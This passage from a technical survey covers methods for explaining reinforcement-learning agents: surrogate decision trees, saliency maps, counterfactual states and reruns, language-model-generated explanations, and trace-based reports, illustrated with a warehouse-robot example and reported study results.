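High fidelity can hide failures in rare states. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions, of which 980 are to keep going along an empty aisle and 20 are to wait at a crossing. A copy that always keeps going has 98% fidelity, but it gets every wait wrong, and the supervisor asks about the waits. Fidelity therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for always choosing the most common action. In two of the games Qian and colleagues used, one type of agent took the same action throughout, so every copy matched it trivially.

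Bastani and colleagues proved that one copy of an agent can agree with it more often than another copy does and still perform worse. In their constructed example, the agent moves along a row of positions and must turn off at one point to collect the largest reward. A copy that never turns agrees with the agent at all but one step and earns nothing. A copy that always moves the opposite way disagrees at nearly every step but reaches another reward that is almost as large.

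They also found that a 31-node tree, which played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in test runs, could fail in a rare state. A program that searches for logical counterexamples showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so a path through the tree would have explained behaviour that the network didn't have.

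Newer results are mixed. Qian and colleagues fitted trees to agents playing the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. For the agents that didn't just repeat one action, the trees earned between 98.9% and 102.7% of the agents' scores in Road Runner and almost exactly matched the agents' scores in Ms. Pac-Man. In the spacecraft landing task, a tree agreed with one agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. Logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features, agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the agent's reward. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a replacement controller. But a copy that earns twice as much as the agent is a poor guide to why the agent does badly.

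Equal performance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree kept a pole balanced on a moving cart in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between a few levels of force, whereas the original network pushed smoothly.

### The right action for the wrong reason

When an engineer fits a tree to the warehouse data, tests for the other robot and for the painted line again work equally well. The fitting algorithm may choose between them arbitrarily, for example by their order in the data file. If the network responds to the line but the tree tests for the robot, the explanation is false even though fidelity is 100%. More records from the same warehouse don't help, and neither does DAgger, because the robot encounters the same crossings when the tree controls it.

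This problem also occurs in real agents. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes trained agents that easily beat the opponent but could not return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. A decision tree fitted to ordinary games could use the ball's position to match most of the agent's moves without showing that the agent depended on the opponent's paddle.

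The choice of features can make such a mistake unavoidable. The Pong network that Bastani and colleagues copied used images of the screen, but their tree used only measurements of the ball and the player's own paddle, so it could not have revealed any reliance on the opponent's paddle. Qian and colleagues instead gave their Atari trees 16 numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. This avoids choosing features by hand, but one of the resulting paths consists of tests that a person cannot interpret, such as whether feature 13 is above 0.81.

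User studies can also miss these errors. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, asked them to work out its action in several states, and scored their answers against the tree's action rather than the original agent's. The study therefore tested whether people could read the tree, but not whether the tree was faithful to the agent.

### The case for using a copy

Fitting a surrogate doesn't require access to the agent's internal units. DAgger needs only the agent's choice in each new state, and VIPER also needs its action values or probabilities. A warehouse could therefore fit a tree to a robot whose manufacturer keeps the network secret. The tree only has to be fitted once, and reading off a path for each new question then takes almost no computation. Even an uncertain path can be useful. If the tree tests for the painted line, the engineer can check whether the robot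 responds to it.

Trees are also much easier to verify than networks. For five situations in Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how much the measurements could change before the tree chose a different action. Each calculation took less than three seconds. For a neural network that used the same measurements, four of the calculations took 12 to 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. After finding the tree's fault in the simplified game, they added one test to the top of the tree and proved that the corrected version never loses.

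Such a proof applies only to the tree, so an engineer who wants to benefit from it can let the tree control the robot in place of the network. The path through the tree is then the process that chose the action, and the tree's fidelity to the old network no longer matters. A faulty sensor can still give the tree wrong inputs.

A tree that copies a network may perform somewhat worse than the network or have to be very large. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. A person could follow one path through it but could hardly read the whole policy. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that the complexity of a learned policy is hard to estimate in advance, so it is difficult to choose a suitable type of copy before trying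 one.

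## Explanations from changing the situation and running the agent again

The rules fitted to the warehouse log make different predictions only for situations that the log doesn't contain, such as a crossing with a painted line and no other robot. An engineer can create such a situation, in a simulator or on the warehouse floor, and see what the robot does. Several explanation methods work this way. Some change the pixels of the image the agent receives, and others change the objects in the scene or the actions of other agents.

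### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the perturbation method, a program blurs each small region of the image in turn, runs the network on the result and records how much the output changes. It gives the strongest colour to the regions with the largest changes. Object saliency covers whole objects with the background colour and records the change in the action values. Jacobian saliency calculates how fast the output would change with each pixel, without altering the image.

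Saliency maps show how sensitive an agent is to parts of its input, but people often read more into them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. All 46 equated the coloured areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims are hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

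The researchers then tested three claims of this kind in versions of two Atari games that they could edit, for instance by moving a wall of bricks. They edited the game instead of blurring the picture so that the agent still received a normal image. Blurring produces images that the game could never show, and a network's response to them may not reflect how it plays.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. People have often said that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and the saliency map showed strong colour around a tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, the colour should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore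 the pattern, which showed that the colour depended heavily on where things were on the screen.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned a different amount of reward in each case, usually because it died early, but the saliency maps looked much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would harm its play.

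In the third test, enemies close to the player in Amidar seemed more salient to people watching, which suggested that the agent had learned to look out for them. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies made no significant difference.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them. They studied agents trained by one method on two games, so the results don't show how often published claims are wrong. In the warehouse, a saliency map with strong colour on the painted line would be a good reason to test the line, but it would not establish what the robot does when the line is missing.

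### The nearest situation with a different action

A counterfactual state is a version of the current state, changed as little as possible, in which the agent would choose a different action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Space Invaders. The agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were missing. A viewer can infer that this enemy mattered to the choice.

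To draw such images, the method trains one network to compress each game image into a code that carries no information about the agent's choice of action. A second network, the generator, rebuilds the image from this code and the agent's action probabilities. The generator therefore has to use the probabilities to draw the parts of the image related to the action. The method then shifts the agent's internal representation of the scene towards the other action, and the generator draws an image to match the resulting probabilities.

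In a user study, people without machine learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent with these images than with no explanation. They also did better than people who saw the most similar real game image in which the agent acted differently. But the method needs access to the agent's internal units and explains single moments rather than the long-term effects of a policy.

Two images can also look alike although the agent would need many actions to get from one situation to the other. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, address this by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose the other action. For a sequence A and a desired action a′, they calculate three quantities, all of which should be low:

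- Reachability, R, is the number of actions in A, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity, F = 1 − Π P(a), is low when the agent itself would be likely to take every action in A. This is a different quantity from the fidelity of a surrogate model.
- Stochastic certainty, S = 1 − P(a′ after A), is low when the agent usually chooses a′ at the end, despite random events on the way.

The score for a sequence is a weighted sum:

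L = αR + βF + γS

Their main test was a small grid world in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the shot, and new ones may appear at random. Suppose the agent moves up and a user asks why it didn't shoot. One answer is a state two moves away with a clear line of fire. If the agent would make those moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, then F = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it goes on to shoot in nine of ten simulations, S = 0.1. With sequences of up to 20 actions, two moves give R = 0.1, so with equal weights of 1 the total is 0.8. Another answer is the state after chopping down a wall, which takes only one action. But if the agent would do that with probability 0.1, F alone is 0.9, so the search would rank the first answer higher.

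RACCER builds a tree of possible action sequences, discards every end state in which the agent doesn't choose the desired action, and returns the remaining one with the lowest score. In the grid world, it found an answer in 75.4% of cases. Most of its failures concerned actions that a well-trained agent would not take in any reachable state. GANterfactual-RL, which generates images, always produced an answer, but the agent chose the desired action in only 58% of the states it generated. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that GANterfactual-RL did badly partly because its designers optimised it for visual tasks.

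After attention checks, their user study had 58 people who saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL and 63 who saw explanations from RACCER. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states with explanations and then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. They were right 76.19% of the time with RACCER and 70.94% with GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.0185).

One agent preferred cheap routes and the other preferred fast ones. Participants picked the right agent for each purpose 53.17% of the time with RACCER and 58.62% with GANterfactual-RL, while guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two methods was not significant. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

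Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, also use only reachable states, but choose unfamiliar ones. A separate exploration policy steers the agent somewhere it rarely goes, then the agent's own policy takes over while a viewer watches. In their test, an agent had learned to reach a goal from one room but usually failed from another. Viewers had to pick its real behaviour in the second room from three videos. Those who had seen it start in unfamiliar places were right 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those who had seen random clips from the first room were right only 4% of the time, apparently because the agent's success there misled them. Each group had only ten people, and the groups did not differ significantly on a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed.

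Because RACCER searches only reachable states, it would miss some explanations in the warehouse. The robot cannot remove a painted line, so RACCER could never return "the same crossing without the line" as an answer.

### Which causes people pick out

Rerunning an agent with different changes can reveal many causes, and an explanation has to pick a few. If a drunk driver hits a tree, the crash would not have happened without the tree, but most people would say the drinking caused it. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed a model of such judgments, now called the counterfactual effect size model, based on the idea that people look for "portable" causes. It assumes that people imagine many ways the event could have gone and judge how strongly each factor affects the outcome across them.

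Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, added a formula for how people imagine these alternatives. The probability of imagining that a factor X has the value x is

s·δ(x) + (1 − s)·Pr(x)

Here δ(x) is 1 if x actually happened and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how likely x was beforehand. The stability parameter s, between 0 and 1, controls how close people stay to the actual event.

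Their main example is a game with two boxes of ten balls. One box has one green ball and nine black balls, and the other has four blue balls and six black balls. A player draws one ball from each box and wins only by drawing both green and blue. Alice draws both and wins. If s is 0.5, people imagine her drawing green with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and blue with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so she wins 0.55 × 0.7 = 38.5% of the imagined games. In these games, winning has a correlation of 0.72 with drawing green and 0.52 with drawing blue. The model therefore predicts that people will give the green ball more credit, although Alice needed both.

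The model fitted average human judgments well in nine datasets from earlier studies. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested it with 47 students and a more complicated system of causes. Its predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average judgments of causes, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for individual students, and the model clearly mispredicted some cases.

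This theory describes which causes people find natural to mention, so it concerns plausibility. An explanation that follows it is faithful only if the reruns it is based on show how the agent behaves.

### AXIS: a language model that chooses the reruns

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, turned this theory into a method called AXIS. It explains one agent's actions in a scene with several agents. A language model chooses what to change, a simulator runs the changed scene, and the language model writes an explanation from the results. The language model has four commands:

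| Command | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| add | Puts in a new agent with a given start and goal | add([2, 68], [−3, 14]) |
| remove | Takes an agent out from the start of the simulation | remove(1) |
| whatif | Makes an agent carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time | whatif(1, [turn], 40) |
| what | Reads an agent's state and action at a given time | what(1, 40) |

The process has six steps:

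1. A user asks a question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"
2. AXIS turns the record of the scene into text, with named manoeuvres such as "change lane" in place of long lists of steering and acceleration values.
3. The language model receives the text and the question and replies with one command.
4. The simulator rewinds or runs forward to the right time, makes the change and plays out the scene. It returns the new movements and the rewards of the vehicle in question.
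5. AXIS turns these results into text, and the language model writes a draft explanation.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to ten rounds, or until the language model replies "DONE". It then writes a final explanation from everything it has received.

In AXIS, the language model chooses which changes to try and how much weight to give each result, and it stopped after about five rounds on average. AXIS does not calculate the correlations in the effect size model.

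In the lane-change example, vehicle 0 is driving in the right-hand lane towards a junction. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes hard to turn right. Vehicle 0 then moves into the left lane. Vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction.

| Command | Result | Language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
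| remove(1) | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying in lane reduced safety, separation and efficiency |
| what(2, 60) | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence on the decision |

The final explanation was that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down. The evidence comes mainly from the second command, since vehicle 0 no longer changed lanes when vehicle 1 was removed. The third command shows what vehicle 0 gained by changing lanes, much like the simulated outcomes that van der Waa and colleagues report to users. The conclusion about vehicle 2 has weaker support, because the "what" command only shows what happened, and a waiting vehicle can still affect how others drive. Running remove(2) would have tested this conclusion.

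With AXIS, the language model GPT-4.1 correctly said that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1, but without the simulator it said of the same manoeuvre that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space. In a preprint of the same paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) also quote an explanation by DeepSeek-R1 that cites its reruns, in which vehicle 0 stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 was unable to merge and when vehicle 1 was absent.

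### How well AXIS performed

The evaluation used five language models, 22 questions and ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles each. Everyone drove sensibly in five scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally in two, and an important vehicle was out of sight in three. Each model explained the scenarios both with AXIS and from the record alone.

A sixth language model, Claude 3.5, did all the judging, and no people took part. It compared each explanation with an expert's description of the scene and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each. With no explanation, it predicted 56% of goals and 53% of manoeuvres correctly. The table shows scores from the record alone, then scores with AXIS.

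| Language model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Manoeuvres predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Gyevnár and colleagues report these as relative gains of at least 7.7% in perceived correctness for all five models and at least 23% in goal prediction for four. Predictions of the next manoeuvre worsened for three models. The researchers suggest that the longer explanations from the stronger reasoning models mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge.

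The evaluation used only 22 questions, so the standard errors are about 0.3 points for correctness and 10 percentage points for goals, and many of the differences could be due to chance. AXIS also had an advantage in the scoring because it wrote an explanation in every round, and the results use the one the judge scored highest on correctness and user preference combined. A real user would not know which round that was.

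Another weakness was that the judge often gave low preference scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, even though people may not want those details. One of the expert descriptions in the preprint also mistakenly has a vehicle changing lanes to the left when it moves right in the scenario. Gyevnár and colleagues say that a study with human participants should come next.

AXIS did worst where the cause was unusual. In one scenario, a vehicle stopped as if to give way, then drove straight on and hit vehicle 0. The language models seemed to treat every driver as following the rules of the road, and they never tried making another driver behave irrationally. When a vehicle was out of sight, they either missed it or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. They could have used the "add" command to test for a hidden vehicle, but most relied on "remove" and "whatif". Llama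 also sometimes removed a vehicle it had not considered before and based its whole explanation on that one result.

Every rerun also depends on the simulator, which only approximates how the other agents would respond. In these tests, standard planning algorithms drove the vehicles. On real roads, a driver might accelerate where the simulated one brakes, and the explanation would then describe an encounter that would not have happened. If the simulator also uses an approximate copy of the agent being explained, the explanation has the same weakness as one from a surrogate model.

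### The warehouse robot again

The warehouse engineer can avoid the second problem by running the robot's own network. Researchers check written claims about agents in a similar way, by editing the situation that the claim is about, and removing an agent can also help to measure its share of a team's result. Here, the engineer needs two reruns of the busy crossing, each with one change:

| Crossing | What the robot does |
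|---|---|
| Other robot and painted line | Waits |
| Painted line only | Waits |
| Other robot only | Goes |

In the new runs, the robot waits when there is a line, even without the other robot, and drives on when the other robot is there but the line isn't. Only one of the three rules that fitted the log equally well, "wait when there is a line", predicts both results. The explanation "it waited because of the other robot" is therefore false.

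In the original scene, the collision component of −7 for going did make the robot wait. Suppose this component stays at −7 when the engineer removes the other robot, although there is nothing left to hit, but changes to −1 when the engineer removes the painted line. Without the line, and with the other components unchanged, going is worth 9 − 1 − 2 = 6, compared with 3 for waiting. The robot waited because its network predicted a collision, but the network based that prediction on the line, not on the other robot.

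Some methods in this section could not have found this. AXIS could have removed the other robot and shown that it wasn't the reason, but it could not have removed the line, because its commands apply only to agents. An image generator trained on pictures from this warehouse might have erased both the robot and the line, because none of those pictures showed one without the other.

The engineer should repeat the test at other crossings and check that removing the line didn't change anything else, such as the brightness of the floor. If the results hold, the robot is dangerous at any busy crossing where the paint has worn away.

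## Explanations written by a separate language model

AXIS uses a language model to turn the results of simulated reruns into prose. Several other methods also use one model to explain another system's decision. The explanations usually read well even when the model has almost no information about the agent, so fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. The methods differ mainly in what information the model receives and whether anything checks its explanations.

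| Writer | What it receives about the agent | Check on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model trained on players' remarks | The situation and the action | None |
| Language model given a tree path | Tests from a simpler copy of the agent | None |
| Language model given a structured log | Recorded actions and results | Code checks every reference to the log |
| Language model that can run the agent | The agent's choices in edited situations | Test runs of the agent |

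### Remarks learned from human players

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining an agent's action as if a person had taken it. They pointed out that people do not always have access to their own reasons and may make up a plausible explanation when pressed, but that listeners still learn something from it.

They tested the idea on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river with floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud while they played, which gave 225 moves, each paired with a remark. The researchers used these remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable sentence for each situation. They then trained a neural network of the kind used to translate between languages to produce a sentence from the state of the game before the move, the move itself and the state afterwards.

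On new moves, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on how crowded the map was, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. But the grammar came from what people had said while playing, so the score measures how well a sentence fits the situation, regardless of what led the agent to make the move.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with more than 2,000 real remarks from sixty players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while a microphone recorded the player's reason, and software transcribed it for the player to correct. The researchers trained a focused version of the network, which received only a 7×7 window around the frog, and a complete version, which received the whole board. The smaller window was enough for a reinforcement-learning agent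 to learn the game. For the same move to the right, the focused version wrote that there were cars to the left and in front, while the complete version wrote that a more central position left more time to react to cars from either side.

Both versions can be written as a function of the state s and the action a:

explanation = g(s,a)

The function g comes from human players and does not take the agent's policy as an input. Two agents that take the same action in the same state therefore get the same explanation, even if one responds to cars and the other to the colour of the road. Suppose a warehouse trained such a network on the remarks of forklift drivers. For a robot waiting at the busy crossing, the network would probably write "I stopped to let the other robot pass", whether the robot stops for other robots or for painted lines, because a driver would give the same reason in either case.

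Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales "don't literally expose the inner workings of an intelligent system" and may need support from other methods when someone wants a more technical account. But the method is fast enough to use while the agent is acting, and people without technical training can understand the rationales.

### How people rated the remarks

In the 2017 study, Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. Participants watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave generated rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed utility values. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the robot that gave rationales than with either of the others. They most often ranked the robot that displayed utility values last, although those values are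 the closest of the three explanations to what such an agent calculates.

In a 2019 study, 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated three explanations of each: the remark that the researchers had picked as the best human one, the network's explanation, and a random remark from the collection. They rated their confidence in the agent, how human the explanation seemed, whether it justified the move and whether it helped them understand the agent. The network's explanations scored significantly better than the random ones and worse than the best human ones. The comparison with random remarks was a weak test, intended only to show that the network's output was not nonsense.

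Another 65 people compared the two versions of the network directly. For confidence in the agent, 48 chose the complete version and 15 chose the other. More people also wanted the complete version's style from a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

These preferences suggest that people may favor an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The complete version can cite a truck at the far side of the board, even though an agent that sees only the 7×7 window cannot have reacted to it. One participant chose the complete version for explaining mistakes because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". But the agent might never have reasoned that way, so the participant could be trying to fix reasoning that does not exist. The ratings also don't measure faithfulness to an agent, because human players made the moves in the videos.

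### A language model with a path through a tree

A large language model can write such remarks without a collection of human examples, but it still needs information about the particular agent. Zhang and colleagues give it a path through a decision tree that imitates the agent's choices. A template turns the path into text, such as a list of the rooms the tree checked. The prompt also describes the environment, explains what a path is and gives some example explanations. The language model then infers from the prompt what the agent was trying to do.

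The researchers tested the method in a simulated search for victims across 20 rooms, using agents with hand-written policies so that they knew the reasons for each agent's moves. Some agents explored every room first, some cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them, and some followed a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims. The language model GPT-4 explained the agents' moves using a tree path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or only the current situation. A human expert then checked whether each explanation identified the agent's real strategy, with 20 explanations in each group.

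| Agent's real strategy | Tree path | Sampled states and actions | Current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The first two rows cover ambiguous situations, in which explorers and rescuers would make the same move. GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent sent to rescue people was rescuing people, so it looked accurate when that was true but got no answers right when the agent was exploring. Only the tree path was strong enough evidence to override this assumption. A language model explaining the warehouse robot would probably similarly assume that robots stop to avoid collisions.

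The tree paths were less useful for details. When an explorer was heading for a room more than one step away, GPT-4 named the right destination in only 25% of cases. In Pac-Man, where general knowledge is very useful, another language model ranked the explanations by how well they matched the facts. GPT-4's explanations ranked first 32% of the time when it was given a tree path and 40% of the time when it was given no information about the policy.

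The researchers also counted hallucinations, which are invented facts or reasoning. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports hallucination rates of 0% to 15% when the language model was given tree paths and 12% to 60% when it was given only the current situation. Giving the model sampled states sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no extra information. The researchers suggest that a language model with little information makes more cautious claims.

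A test based only on predictions would have ranked the worse explanations higher for agents on the fixed route. GPT-4 used its own explanations to predict these agents' next moves. With sampled states, it was right 65% of the time because it noticed that the agents kept moving north and south, but it never identified why. With tree paths, it usually identified the strategy but predicted only 40% of the moves, because a path contains only the tests behind the current action.

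### What readers noticed

In the 2023 study, 40 people gave 1,106 answers about which of two explanations was more helpful. They could see the agent's later moves, so they could partly check the explanations. They preferred explanations based on tree paths to those based on sampled states and to the plain list of tests. They did not prefer explanations by a human expert. About half of the explanations based on sampled states contained hallucinations, but people liked those no less than the accurate ones.

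Zhang and colleagues also let ten people question the language model about its explanations for five minutes at a time. People found this helpful when the agent was exploring, but not when it was rescuing. They had not expected it to explore because, like GPT-4, they had assumed that it would go straight for victims.

The 2025 study measured both understanding and preference. Twenty-nine people watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Their odds of being right were at least four times as high with explanations based on tree paths as with no explanation, with sampled states or with the plain list of tests. The odds did not differ significantly between tree-path and expert explanations. But when asked which explanation was more helpful, people significantly preferred the expert's, and they had no significant preference between tree paths and sampled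 states.

In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also could not reliably spot hallucinations, and the ones they marked had no significant relationship to the actual ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent hallucinations because they cannot rely on users to catch them.

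Even a language model that sticks to the path can pass on a mistake in the tree. If the tree fitted to the warehouse log tests for the other robot, the language model will accurately describe the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanation may not match the agent's real decision process, but argue that it only has to be faithful enough for its purpose. People live with pets and with each other using rough ideas of what the other is thinking. This defence is fair if a worker only wants to know whether the robot will stop, but it fails if an engineer wants to know why the robot might not stop when the paint wears off.

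### Reports built from an execution trace

A tree path suits an agent with a short list of actions and named features, but language-model agents leave execution traces, which can be very long. Most earlier tools for reading these traces were for developers, who could use them to find which agent in a group had made a mistake. Vineis and colleagues instead produce reports for the people who use the agent.

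The method first sorts the log into steps and labels each entry, for example as a tool input, a tool output, an error or a reflection (a comment the agent wrote to itself). A language model then splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately. If a user tells a warehouse agent to send a parcel to a free loading bay with a charger, the requirements are that the bay is free and that it has a charger.

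At each step, the method records three things about every requirement:

- **Commitment:** whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled.
- **Internal evidence:** whether something the agent itself wrote, such as a reflection or a tool input, supports it.
- **External evidence:** whether something the environment returned, such as a tool output, supports it.

A language model proposes these entries and cites the log for each one. Ordinary code then rejects any citation that points to a missing entry or to the wrong kind of entry. An item without a valid citation stays open. The code combines the three answers into one of eight labels:

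| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The last four labels mark mismatches between what the agent did and what it had evidence for. Suppose the warehouse agent looks up bay 4, the system returns "free", and the agent sends the parcel there, treating both requirements as settled. "The bay is free" is externally grounded, but "the bay has a charger" is ungrounded, because nothing in the log supports it. If the agent had ignored the result and looked up the same bay again, the label for "the bay is free" would have been "missed external evidence".

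Finally, a language model turns the completed report into prose, under instructions to mention only what the report contains. For example, the user might read that the agent confirmed bay 4 was free but never checked for a charger.

If the agent had written "bay 4 has a charger" without looking it up, the requirement could still be labeled self grounded, which is not a mismatch. A false memory would then count as evidence. The method is not meant to judge whether the agent was right, but a user who sees "grounded" may well assume that the agent was.

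### How the reports compared with plain prompting

Vineis and colleagues collected 548 traces from three agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the traces, people wrote a reference report by hand. The researchers then compared their own method with a single prompt that asked the same language model to fill in the same kind of report. The score is the share of the reference's requirements, counted at every step, that a report gets right:

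score = Σ matched(t) / Σ required(t)

Here required(t) is the number of requirements in the reference at step t, and matched(t) is how many of them the generated report represents correctly. If the reference has three requirements at each of ten steps and the report gets 24 of these 30 entries right, the score is 0.8.

The full method averaged 0.816, and plain prompting averaged 0.061. The second figure is low partly because any mistake in an entry, including a wrong citation, counts against that entry. Still, 74% of the prompted reports scored zero, and none of the others did. The full method did best on two agents the researchers had built, scoring 0.904 and 0.842, and worst on traces from an outside collection, scoring 0.644. Those traces mostly contained the agent's own reasoning, without explicit tool calls, so there was less to check against.

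People also rated the prose explanations produced by the full method, by the same narrator working from a prompted report, and by the language model when asked to summarise the raw log directly.

| Share of explanations rated positively | Full method | Prompted report | Direct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the essential information | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

The direct summaries seemed fairly complete, but for 46% of them, raters disagreed outright that the summary was faithful to the log. Raters found that 90% of the explanations based on the prompted reports matched the report they came from, but the reports themselves were flawed. Checking an explanation only against its report would have missed this.

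A language model judged the same explanations much more leniently than people did. Of the 23 direct summaries that both rated for overall quality, people approved of 22% and the language model approved of 83%. The model did better on faithfulness when it could compare an explanation with the full method's report, and it identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful to the log.

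Direct summarization also produced no summary for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts each, and the quality comparison excludes these. Some traces were too long for the free version of the language model the researchers used, so a larger limit might have reduced the number of failures. The ratings by people cover only 12 different questions, all with fairly clear goals. An agent that writes software or negotiates with a customer may have requirements that are harder to list.

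### Faithful to the log

These reports are faithful under the record standard, so they can be no better than the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists what a log should contain for every tool call: the tool, the format it expects, the values the agent supplied, the result, and the later steps that used that result. The survey also describes work that tracks where each supplied value came from. If the warehouse log omits this, a report can show that the agent chose bay 4 but not whether the number came from the user, came from a search result or had no source.

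Even a complete log does not establish what caused an action. The method infers commitment from the agent's next action, but an agent can act as though something were settled without having used the evidence. If a robot's log records that it detected both another robot and a line before it waited, the explanation "another robot is near" would be externally grounded even if the controller had stopped because of the line.

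*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots that write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded traces, but to assess mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns what drives the computation, they must change something and observe the effect. Chaduvula and colleagues note that developers rarely build counterfactual tests into agent workflows, although these could help verify explanations.

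### FAX: testing each claim on the agent

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built such tests into the writing process. Their method, FAX, is for systems in which a language model answers questions about a separate policy by calling explanation tools. Unlike AXIS, FAX checks a finished draft by attempting to disprove its claims.

The language model has four tools. SHAP, an attribution method, estimates how much each feature contributed to a choice. HIGHLIGHTS picks out important moments from the current run. A counterfactual tool searches for small changes to the situation that would make the policy act differently. A state-editing tool changes the features the language model specifies and reports the action the policy then takes.

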